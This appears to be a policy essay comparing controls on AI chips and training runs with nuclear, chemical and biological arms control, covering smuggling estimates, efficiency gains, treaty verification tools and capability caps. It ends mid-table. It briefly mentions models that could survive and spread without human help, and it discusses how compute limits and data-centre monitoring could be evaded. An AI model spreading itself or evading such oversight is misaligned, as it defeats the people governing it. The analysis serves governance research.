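The comparison between AI chips and fissile material is strongest at production. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, as Peter Barnett of MIRI notes in *The Closing Window* (2026). The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and three companies make nearly all of it. The factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. More countries can enrich uranium than can make a leading AI chip.

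Some people doubt that controlling chips gives anyone much leverage. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the security researcher Muhammad Amir points out that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing advanced chips for a Huawei phone. But a large AI model needs tens of thousands of bigger chips, while a phone needs only one. In March the Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that a new American rule could let China buy up to a million Nvidia H200 chips. Those would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could produce this year.

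The rule followed President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow such sales, so the government that controlled the chokepoint chose to relax its restrictions. The United States did something similar in the 1950s, when it shared civilian nuclear reactors under its Atoms for Peace programme to win influence. This brought more countries closer to being able to make bomb fuel.

Large data centres are also fairly easy to find. They use as much electricity as a town, and satellites can photograph them, whereas Iran put a uranium centrifuge plant inside a mountain. Ownership of AI computing power has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a non-profit, calculates that five American companies held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

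Control is difficult because many chips are outside those companies. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. It estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Owners other than the five companies held 29% of these, or nearly six million. Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Even 100,000 is only 0.5% of what manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips that Google designs for AI.

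Nobody has to declare AI chips to an inspectorate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* draws its counts from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. These counts are useful for following the industry, but an inspector looking for one missing cluster would need an inventory of chips.

Smuggling makes the gap worse. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power, enough for six clusters of 100,000 each. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total higher, at 2.7 or 2.8 million, partly because it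 includes Western cloud services. The smuggled share of that total would be about a quarter.

Customs records also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Prosecutors have become more active against chip smuggling but probably reach only a small part of it. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers (relayed in China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the case involves about a thousand chips. American authorities have charged 17 people in six investigations involving chips worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed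 over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

Few people would say that nuclear controls were working if a third of a country's plutonium had been smuggled in. The comparison is slightly unfair to chip export controls, because they try to keep chips out of China and don't require it to account for the chips it has. If China joined a treaty, Chinese companies could declare their chips without losing them, but they would still have a reason to hide some if they expected to cheat or expected others to.

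Chips also have far more legitimate uses than bomb-grade uranium, which civilians need only in small amounts, mostly for research reactors. An owner can switch a chip from scientific simulation to training a forbidden model by changing the software. Denying chips to everyone would stop a great deal of harmless work, so governments would have to track how people use most chips to prevent misuse.

Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because they don't last as long. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so any that inspectors miss remains dangerous for tens of thousands of years. Chips fail or become obsolete within several years. If governments could track all new production, which Barnett considers much easier than finding chips already sold, the hidden stock would gradually matter less. This holds only if a dangerous model needs as much computing power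 in ten years as it does now.

### The input with no nuclear counterpart

After eighty years of bomb design, estimates of how much plutonium to guard differ only by a factor of two, from 4 kg to 8 kg. AI developers, by contrast, keep finding ways to do the same work with less compute, by designing better models, choosing better training data and adjusting the weights more effectively. Barnett cites estimates by Anson Ho, Aaron Scher and others that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

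The estimates are so far apart partly because researchers measure different things. Some compare how accurately models predict the next word of a text, then calculate how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. This method tends to give figures near the bottom of the range, and it leaves out most of the later training that teaches a model to solve problems. Others use scores on tests of subjects such as mathematics and programming, and look for the cheapest new model that matches an earlier top scorer. Their figures are higher because they include gains from later training, better data, and training small models on stronger models' answers. These figures may also be inflated if developers have prepared their models for the tests.

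This matters for restraint because if every developer stopped before building superintelligence, a small group could not train its own model on a superintelligence's answers. It would have to invent the methods itself, which Heninger thinks is much harder than copying. The high estimates are therefore probably a better guide to how fast others can match an existing model than to how fast somebody could build an unprecedented one. This is an inference, since no one has measured efficiency gains under a halt.

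How long a limit on compute works depends on how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous system falls. Suppose such a system now needs 100 times the compute that the rules permit, and that the amount it needs falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years it needs 100/*g*ᵗ times the permitted amount, so it comes within the limit when *g*ᵗ = 100, or *t* = ln(100)/ln(*g*). That takes 4.2 years if *g* = 3 and 1.1 years if *g* = 60.

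| Compute needed at the start, as a multiple of the limit | Years until the margin is gone, *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Starting with a limit ten times lower adds only about two years at the slow rate and less than seven months at the fast one. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each time they would catch more harmless work and have to monitor smaller clusters.

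The calculation also assumes that somebody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. Barnett stresses that nobody does, because developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantities, which may themselves be debatable.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. He assumes they would follow a plan like the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. Governments would prohibit training above a compute threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centres and track new chips. They would also restrict research that made the threshold easier to evade. People could keep running existing models, because Barnett does not regard those as catastrophically dangerous.

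He lists fifteen developments that could defeat this plan or make it much harder to carry out, and judges how reversible each would be. Some are political, such as a war between the United States and China, or voters becoming so dependent on AI that they oppose any limit. He thinks a refusal to accept inspectors could be reversed, because leaders can change their minds.

The spread of hardware would be hard to reverse. Barnett worries about smuggling, and also that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres. Each state would have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips, which would be harder than complying with the ban.

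Distributed training could make existing hardware more dangerous. Developers normally train a large model in one place, or a few, because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Companies and smaller groups are publishing methods that let separate clusters train one model with much less communication. If these methods became good enough, a developer could spread a forbidden training run across many clusters, each small enough to be legal. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or relying on intelligence agencies, but either would make controls more intrusive and less certain.

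Barnett thinks five of the fifteen would be almost impossible to undo. Two concern knowledge: continued efficiency gains, and a new approach to AI that would need far less compute. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of one, and the release of models that can survive and spread without human help. His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could substantially help build a more dangerous successor, and models that somebody could modify to do so.

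### Why training is easier to stop than use

A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the largest publicly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Finding every machine able to run a dangerous model would therefore be a much larger task for inspectors than watching the biggest data centres. For this reason, Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model.

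Developers train a model on many chips at once and save its weights repeatedly along the way, so copies exist before training is finished. A company could delete them all and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. South Africa, by contrast, could dismantle its six bombs and let inspectors check its account of the uranium they had contained.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, governments can no longer halt the model's use by asking that company to stop. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the leaders were free to download, and that users could cheaply retrain them to remove their safeguards. If that lag persisted, a dangerous ability that first appeared in a private model would be available to nearly everyone a generation later, however carefully the first developer guarded it. The lag is therefore a rough measure of how long governments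 have to react. It is not fixed, because a compute threshold would also apply to whoever trains the public model.

Barnett's contrast between training and use is convincing for abilities that one copy of a model can supply, such as advice on making a weapon, but weaker for abilities that depend on scale. Although a few chips might run one automated researcher, a company that wanted a hundred thousand running day and night would again need a large data centre. Barnett allows for this when he discusses models that become more capable by running for longer. If dangerous results need enough computation, they may be possible only on clusters that governments already watch. A slow automated researcher in a hidden cluster could still look for efficiency gains that would make the next one faster.

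### How long the chokepoint could last

Even if the West keeps control of advanced chips for five to ten years, as estimates cited by Dodge and Hochberg suggest, better algorithms could make that control ineffective sooner by reducing the computing power needed. Nuclear controls had a much easier start, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb did not fall a hundredfold while they were developing. Even so, by Robichaud's account, they took about three decades to become strong, with India's test and the discovery of Iraq's programme as warnings along the way.

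Limits on research could gain time even if they didn't stop all progress. If they cut the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5, a hundredfold margin would last more than eleven years instead of four, and a cut to 1.2 would make it last twenty-five. A ban on large training runs might by itself slow these gains somewhat, because researchers often need large experiments to test whether promising methods still work at scale. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research.

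He suggests tracking the leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Because so few people can advance the frontier, a government that recruited many of them into a secret programme might struggle to hide their disappearance from public life. But researchers can move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and states that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of classified laboratories too.

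The precedents for restricting knowledge are not encouraging. Szilárd had limited success at best in keeping fission research secret, and American controls on encryption collapsed. Geoengineering researchers did hold back for years, but they had no large financial incentive to publish. Efficiency research, by contrast, is worth a great deal to AI companies even if they never build a larger model, because a method that makes training cheaper may also cut the cost of the products they already sell. A rule that prohibited only dangerous efficiency gains would be very hard to write.

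Barnett's other proposals are less ambitious. He wants governments to track existing chips, keep chipmaking equipment out of more countries and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He says these measures would cost relatively little today. Encouraging customers to rent would give more business to the few large companies that own most of the chips, a drawback he doesn't discuss. Several of those companies also develop AI, and he expects AI companies to use their influence against restraint.

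The argument for research limits also depends on people doing the research. Once models can find efficiency gains with little human help, interviewing scientists will no longer reveal much. Governments would then have to control how people run those models, which is the task Barnett hopes to avoid.

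## Whether forbidden and permitted AI work can be told apart

An inspector who counts chips can learn how much computing power a country has, but not whether anyone is using it to train a forbidden model. Arms-control negotiators have long faced versions of this problem, because almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe dual-use technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship by its guns and armour, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

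A treaty needs more monitoring when forbidden and permitted work are hard to tell apart, and that monitoring exposes more secrets when the technology is highly integrated into both civilian industry and the military. Suppose two countries agreed to ban armed drones. A factory making them might look like one making drones for farmers, so inspectors would have to go inside. They could then learn how the firm's commercial drones work, where the country's other military drones are weak, and how fast it could build more in a war. A government might refuse to admit inspectors even if it did not intend to cheat.

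| Combination | Obstacle to a treaty | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | Small | Long-range missiles from about 1970 | American and Soviet limits, at first without inspections |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | Inspectors need close access but see few unrelated secrets | Nuclear technology | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | Inspections would expose a lot but are less necessary | Warships | Limits in 1922 and 1930, checked by each side's own intelligence |
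| Hard to tell apart, many uses | Inspectors need close access and would see too much | Anti-satellite weapons from about 1970 | Three failed rounds of talks |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". To test the theory, they listed every type of weapon or weapon-carrying vehicle that states have used since the Industrial Revolution, and compared the list with the text of every arms-control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They ended up with 24 technologies and rated each as high or low on both properties. Some changed over time, so there were 29 cases in total.

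Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. States reached an agreement only on biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no way to verify compliance. By contrast, states agreed on limits in many of the sixteen cases where the technology had many uses but was easy to recognise.

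The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose forbidden and permitted uses became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and space rockets, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets still used open launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles.

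American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons. In 1978 the Soviets wanted to count the forthcoming Space Shuttle as one, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Poor relations can't fully explain the failure, because the same governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979.

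Five cases are very few, and cyber weapons and recent drones have not existed for long. Vaynman and Volpe also made the ratings themselves, and they count the biological convention as support for their theory because it works badly. That makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any treaty in the dead zone could turn out to have some flaw.

### The chemical and biological conventions

Chemical and biological weapons both grow out of large civilian industries, yet one treaty has inspectors and the other does not.

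The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in a quantity that suits that purpose. Inspectors cannot observe a purpose, so the convention also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with almost no civilian use, such as sarin, and a country may keep no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, including thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

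Companies must report annual production above a threshold, which is higher for more common chemicals. The threshold is one tonne for thiodiglycol and 30 tonnes for phosgene. Governments pass these declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit a selection of plants. Any member country can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, although none is known to have done so.

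The convention protects trade secrets too. Plant managers can negotiate what inspectors see, and inspectors can set their chemical analyser to report only whether a sample contains a listed chemical. The chemical industry helped work out the rules and supported the treaty.

By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators later blamed its air force for more attacks with sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is not on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals because so many industries use it.

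The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no list of controlled agents and no inspectors. Members have agreed to exchange annual reports, but many don't send them. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, and it went on to expand its weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, employing tens of thousands of people at the programme's height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

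From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk, the two problems the theory predicts. But technology was not the only obstacle. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that negotiators also disagreed about defensive research and export controls.

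The chemical and biological weapons treaties differ partly for physical reasons. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, so a large quantity is a useful warning sign. But a flask of bacteria can be grown into a stockpile, and the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe's theory is less helpful in explaining the role of secrecy. They place chemical technology outside the dead zone because chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, but they describe biological weapons the same way.

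### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators also have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so they argued over how many suspicious sites inspectors could visit each year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left underground testing legal.

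According to Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

A made-up example shows why science could not settle the matter. Suppose seismometers picked up 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, and ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test with three visits and a 53% chance with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But no calculation could show whether those odds would deter Moscow or satisfy the US Senate.

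Opponents of a ban could also use this doubt. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the size of the effect depended on the rock, and digging the cavity might expose the cheating. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, says opponents could assume that evasion was easy and insist that any remaining chance of it ruled out a treaty. He expects the same argument over AI. Negotiators would have to decide how large a secret training run they needed to detect, how quickly and with what probability, and opponents could present each new idea for evasion as proof that the whole agreement was unverifiable.

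### Where AI falls on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe predict that international efforts to control military AI will fail. A system's purpose is hidden in its code, so inspectors would need to see its inner workings. But armed forces and companies will use AI for so many other purposes that this access would reveal far too much. They suggest that governments limit what states do with AI instead of what they build, though others could then respond only after the damage was done.

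The United States and China took a small step in that direction after their September summit by agreeing to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. Even this raises the problem of secrecy. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

The 24 technologies did not include AI because the list covers complete weapons, not components or production tools. Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and supercomputers as hard to distinguish and widely used, but they excluded both from the test, partly because states had shown little interest in limiting them by agreement. The prediction about AI therefore extends the theory to a new kind of case.

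The theory is also about telling military work from civilian work, but a treaty against superintelligence would forbid developing it for either purpose. If the treaty banned every training run above a certain size, inspectors would need to know a run's size, but not who wanted the model or why. A general halt could therefore be easier to check than a ban on one military use, even though states would have to give up more.

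Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept in *The Manhattan Trap* that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. They also think no economy would depend on the project until it succeeded. States could keep the project's data centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would not see unrelated secrets.

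The claim about the economy is the weak point. AI companies make money from each improvement in their general models, so the cluster that might one day train a superintelligence is probably also training next year's commercial product. Inspectors would therefore enter some of the most valuable industrial sites in the world.

A large cluster is easy to see, but it is hard to tell what it is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that used measurements such as power consumption and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. That result applies to data centres whose owners cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an owner who is trying to disguise the work. The software also distinguishes only training from other computing, not forbidden training from permitted training.

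An inspector might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are training. Daley warns that the answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. As long as dangerous models need huge training runs, quantity is a warning sign for AI, as it is for chemical weapons. It would not help an inspector find a copied file of weights, which, like a flask of bacteria, can be dangerous even though it is small.

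Governments could also deliberately make military AI easier to tell from civilian AI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose that a group of leading states and companies agree to run military AI on separate hardware and networks, or to build in a marker that civilian models lack. Their precedent is the missile silo, which governments built to protect missiles but which also made them easy to tell from space rockets. Similar rules might help with a limit on AI in weapons. But a participant could cheat by leaving out the marker, and the rules would not address a dangerous model built by a civilian company.

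### Checking a data centre without learning its secrets

Engineers are trying to reduce the conflict between detection and secrecy. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, divide the job into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what its owner says it is. They must also confirm that nobody is doing undeclared work, either at a known data centre or at a hidden one. The paper describes six largely separate methods:

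- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Governments could start using the last three soon, but how well those methods worked would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal those people were. Cheaters could probably evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

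*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would monitor all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. For each piece of data it would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the contents. The inspector would keep the codes and the owner would keep the data. Later the inspector would choose some codes, and the owner would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the work the owner had declared without showing it to the inspector. The chemical inspectors' analyser works on a similar principle.

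Random checks are much easier to carry out here than they were in 1963. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one. However, checking records cannot detect an undeclared data centre, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of hidden sites to others. Their device is meant to stop an owner from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work, but it would not directly prevent the work. It exists only as a design, although they estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

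Other tools are further from being ready. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts its operations, are the least mature. According to an estimate in the review, such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. That is about as long as chip production may stay concentrated enough for the plan to work.

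Much of this research also leaves out politics. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses only the technical feasibility of chip tracking and inspections, and excludes commercial and sovereignty objections. In Vaynman and Volpe's theory, those are the objections that keep inspectors out.

Daley argues that better monitoring could even make agreement harder. He imagines the United States and China promising to declare every training run above a certain size. A joint secretariat would receive limited records of how each side used its chips. But AI can draw unexpected conclusions from dull data, and it might combine these records with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory planned to finish its next model. A government would also have to worry about what future AI could infer from records it had already handed over.

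So the government would release less. Its rival would then be less sure that the government was complying, and opponents of the deal in the rival's capital would demand more access. That demand would increase the original fear of spying, leading the government to release even less.

The history of satellites suggests that this need not happen. Reconnaissance satellites showed each superpower far more than the other's missile silos, yet in 1972 the two governments agreed not to interfere with the satellites they used to check their treaties. They had little to lose by agreeing, though, because the satellites were already overhead. By contrast, a government can refuse to provide records from inside a data centre, so Daley's argument is strongest for monitoring that needs the other side's permission.

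He suggests designing each channel so that the inspected country can check exactly what information leaves through it, and having both countries test the tools together before negotiations begin. Scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

### How much cheating restraint could survive

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty are widely regarded as successes, despite violations by Syria and North Korea. Both greatly reduced a danger without ending it. Whether restraint over advanced AI could survive a violation depends on what a single violator could do.

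People who think a single superintelligence could kill everyone have good reason to say that an AI treaty could not tolerate violations. Syria's gas attacks did not endanger every other member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. On their view, an AI treaty that stopped 99 dangerous projects but missed the hundredth would have failed. Small risks also add up over time. Suppose ten countries each had an independent 1% chance per year of secretly building a superintelligence. The chance that at least one would succeed within 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. At 0.1% per year, it is still 18%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, concludes that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman).

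Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. They argue that a state that understands the danger has no reason to build superintelligence unless it expects someone else to. In their simple game, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back earns 10*p* on average and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

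That figure depends on being left behind scoring only one point worse than a race. If holding back alone scored −100, because the winner could dominate the state that did so, that state would need to be about 93% sure. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which makes the higher figure more plausible. The lower figure is right only if leaders think joining a race would be nearly as disastrous as being left behind.

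Imperfect inspections can still make cheating harder. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that Iran had more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had already accepted safeguards. Other states also don't have to wait for proof of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that other states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

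But monitors must discover a violation in time. Daley writes that if they discover a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model, they have information but no warning. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme for nearly twenty years under a treaty without inspectors, while training a leading model takes weeks or months. Inspectors would have more time if the treaty stopped development well short of the dangerous point. A violator would then need several forbidden runs or discoveries to reach that point, and each would give inspectors another chance to catch it.

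## Whether a numerical limit can hold back a technology that improves by degrees

Inspectors can catch a violation only if the rules state where a violation begins. AI improves gradually, so negotiators would have to choose that point themselves. Negotiators have done this for other technologies by agreeing on capability caps, which are numerical limits on what a technology may do or on a measurable proxy for that capability, such as a ship's weight.

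### Battleships by the ton

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all planned new battleships that they could hardly afford. Scharre and Lamberth say the wish to avoid a costly race was a main reason for the limits agreed in Washington in 1922. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw a strategic gain, because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too.

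The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire to keep up to 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of this kind could exceed 35,000 tons. Japanese planners thought they needed at least 70% of the American tonnage to win a war, but the compromise gave them 60%.

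The negotiators defined a ship's weight as its displacement when ready for war, with crew, ammunition and food aboard but no fuel. A navy that had to cross the Pacific could therefore carry more fuel without using up its allowance. The treaty listed every large ship each country could keep, and governments had to tell each other when they started a replacement and how big it would be. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch, so the treaty could work without inspectors.

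The cap stopped the battleship race, but competition moved to smaller ships. Other warships could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and countries could build as many as they liked. *Treaty Cruiser* notes that 10,000 tons became the minimum as well as the maximum. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* says that France and Japan in particular built cruisers and submarines to make up for having fewer battleships.

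Aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count towards any total either. The treaty also encouraged larger carriers by letting each country convert two big hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, both on the treaty's scrapping list, and used them in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

Negotiators took eight years to deal with the cruisers. Talks in Geneva failed in 1927, and according to Hall (1982) the failure left British-American relations at their lowest point of the period. The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also restricted the guns on small carriers. Japan walked out of the next round of talks in January 1936, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year. According to the U.S. Naval Institute,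 American and British leaders were not alarmed because they were sure they could win an arms race.

### Missile launchers and warheads

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Americans could keep 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviets about 1,600, with separate ceilings for submarines. These figures reflected what each side had already built or begun, and nobody claimed they marked a safe level. Negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could count them. A missile silo, for example, is hard to hide because it is a large concrete hole that takes months to dig.

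But the number of silos is a good measure of danger only if each missile carries one warhead. The Americans had begun deploying missiles with three warheads that could each hit a different target in 1970, and they soon had submarine missiles that carried about ten. The agreement did not limit warheads, and the Soviets began deploying their own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s. The number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled over the decade, while the number of launchers hardly changed.

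Satellites could not see inside a missile's nose cone, so the negotiators of a 1979 treaty agreed to count every missile of a given type as carrying several warheads if the country had ever tested that type with them. The US Senate never approved the treaty. START, signed in 1991, limited the warheads themselves, to 6,000 on each side. Scher and colleagues cite START as a precedent for setting a cap below current levels, because each side had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

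New START, signed in 2010, lowered the ceiling to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The count was still partly a convention, because a bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry many. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, and in September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump preferred to negotiate a new treaty, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

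The expiry of New START left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit. Many American missiles carry fewer warheads than they could, so the United States could add hundreds of warheads without building new silos.

### Explosions that seismologists measured differently

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test any nuclear weapon with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was a political compromise that ruled out the largest tests but let both sides continue most of their weapons work. They had already moved their tests underground, so each had to estimate the other's yields using distant seismometers.

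A bigger explosion produces a bigger tremor, but the tremor's size also depends on the rock. For the American site in Nevada, seismologists related the magnitude *m* to the yield *Y* in kilotons by roughly *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on older and colder rock that transmits seismic waves better, so the relation there was closer to *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*. A test of exactly 150 kilotons would register about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet test would estimate its yield at more than 450 kilotons, three times the limit.

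In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations of the limit, but many seismologists thought the American formula for estimating yields was wrong. In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its tests on site. The visitors ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. A new protocol allowed such measurements for larger tests. Both governments had promised since 1976 to respect the limit, but the treaty took effect only in December 1990, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test.

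Scher and colleagues credit the limit with somewhat hindering the development of larger warheads. That seems to overstate its effect. The American B83 bomb, with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, entered service in 1983. Its designers could test it at reduced yield and calculate how it would perform at full yield. Improvements in missile accuracy, which the treaty did not cover, also made very large warheads less necessary.

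### Uranium at 3.67%

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67% uranium-235 for 15 years. That is enough to fuel an ordinary power station, whereas weapons usually need about 90%. However, most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is already done by the time it reaches 3.67%.

Natural uranium contains about 140 unwanted atoms for every atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 3.67% leaves about 26 unwanted atoms per useful one, so a plant has already removed four-fifths of them. Engineers measure the effort exactly in separative work units. They give uranium with a fraction *x* of uranium-235 the value

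V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]

The work needed is the value of the product plus the value of the waste minus the value of the starting material, each multiplied by its mass. If the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 193 units of work from natural uranium, but only 69 from uranium already enriched to 3.67%.

| Starting material | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done |
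|---|---|---|
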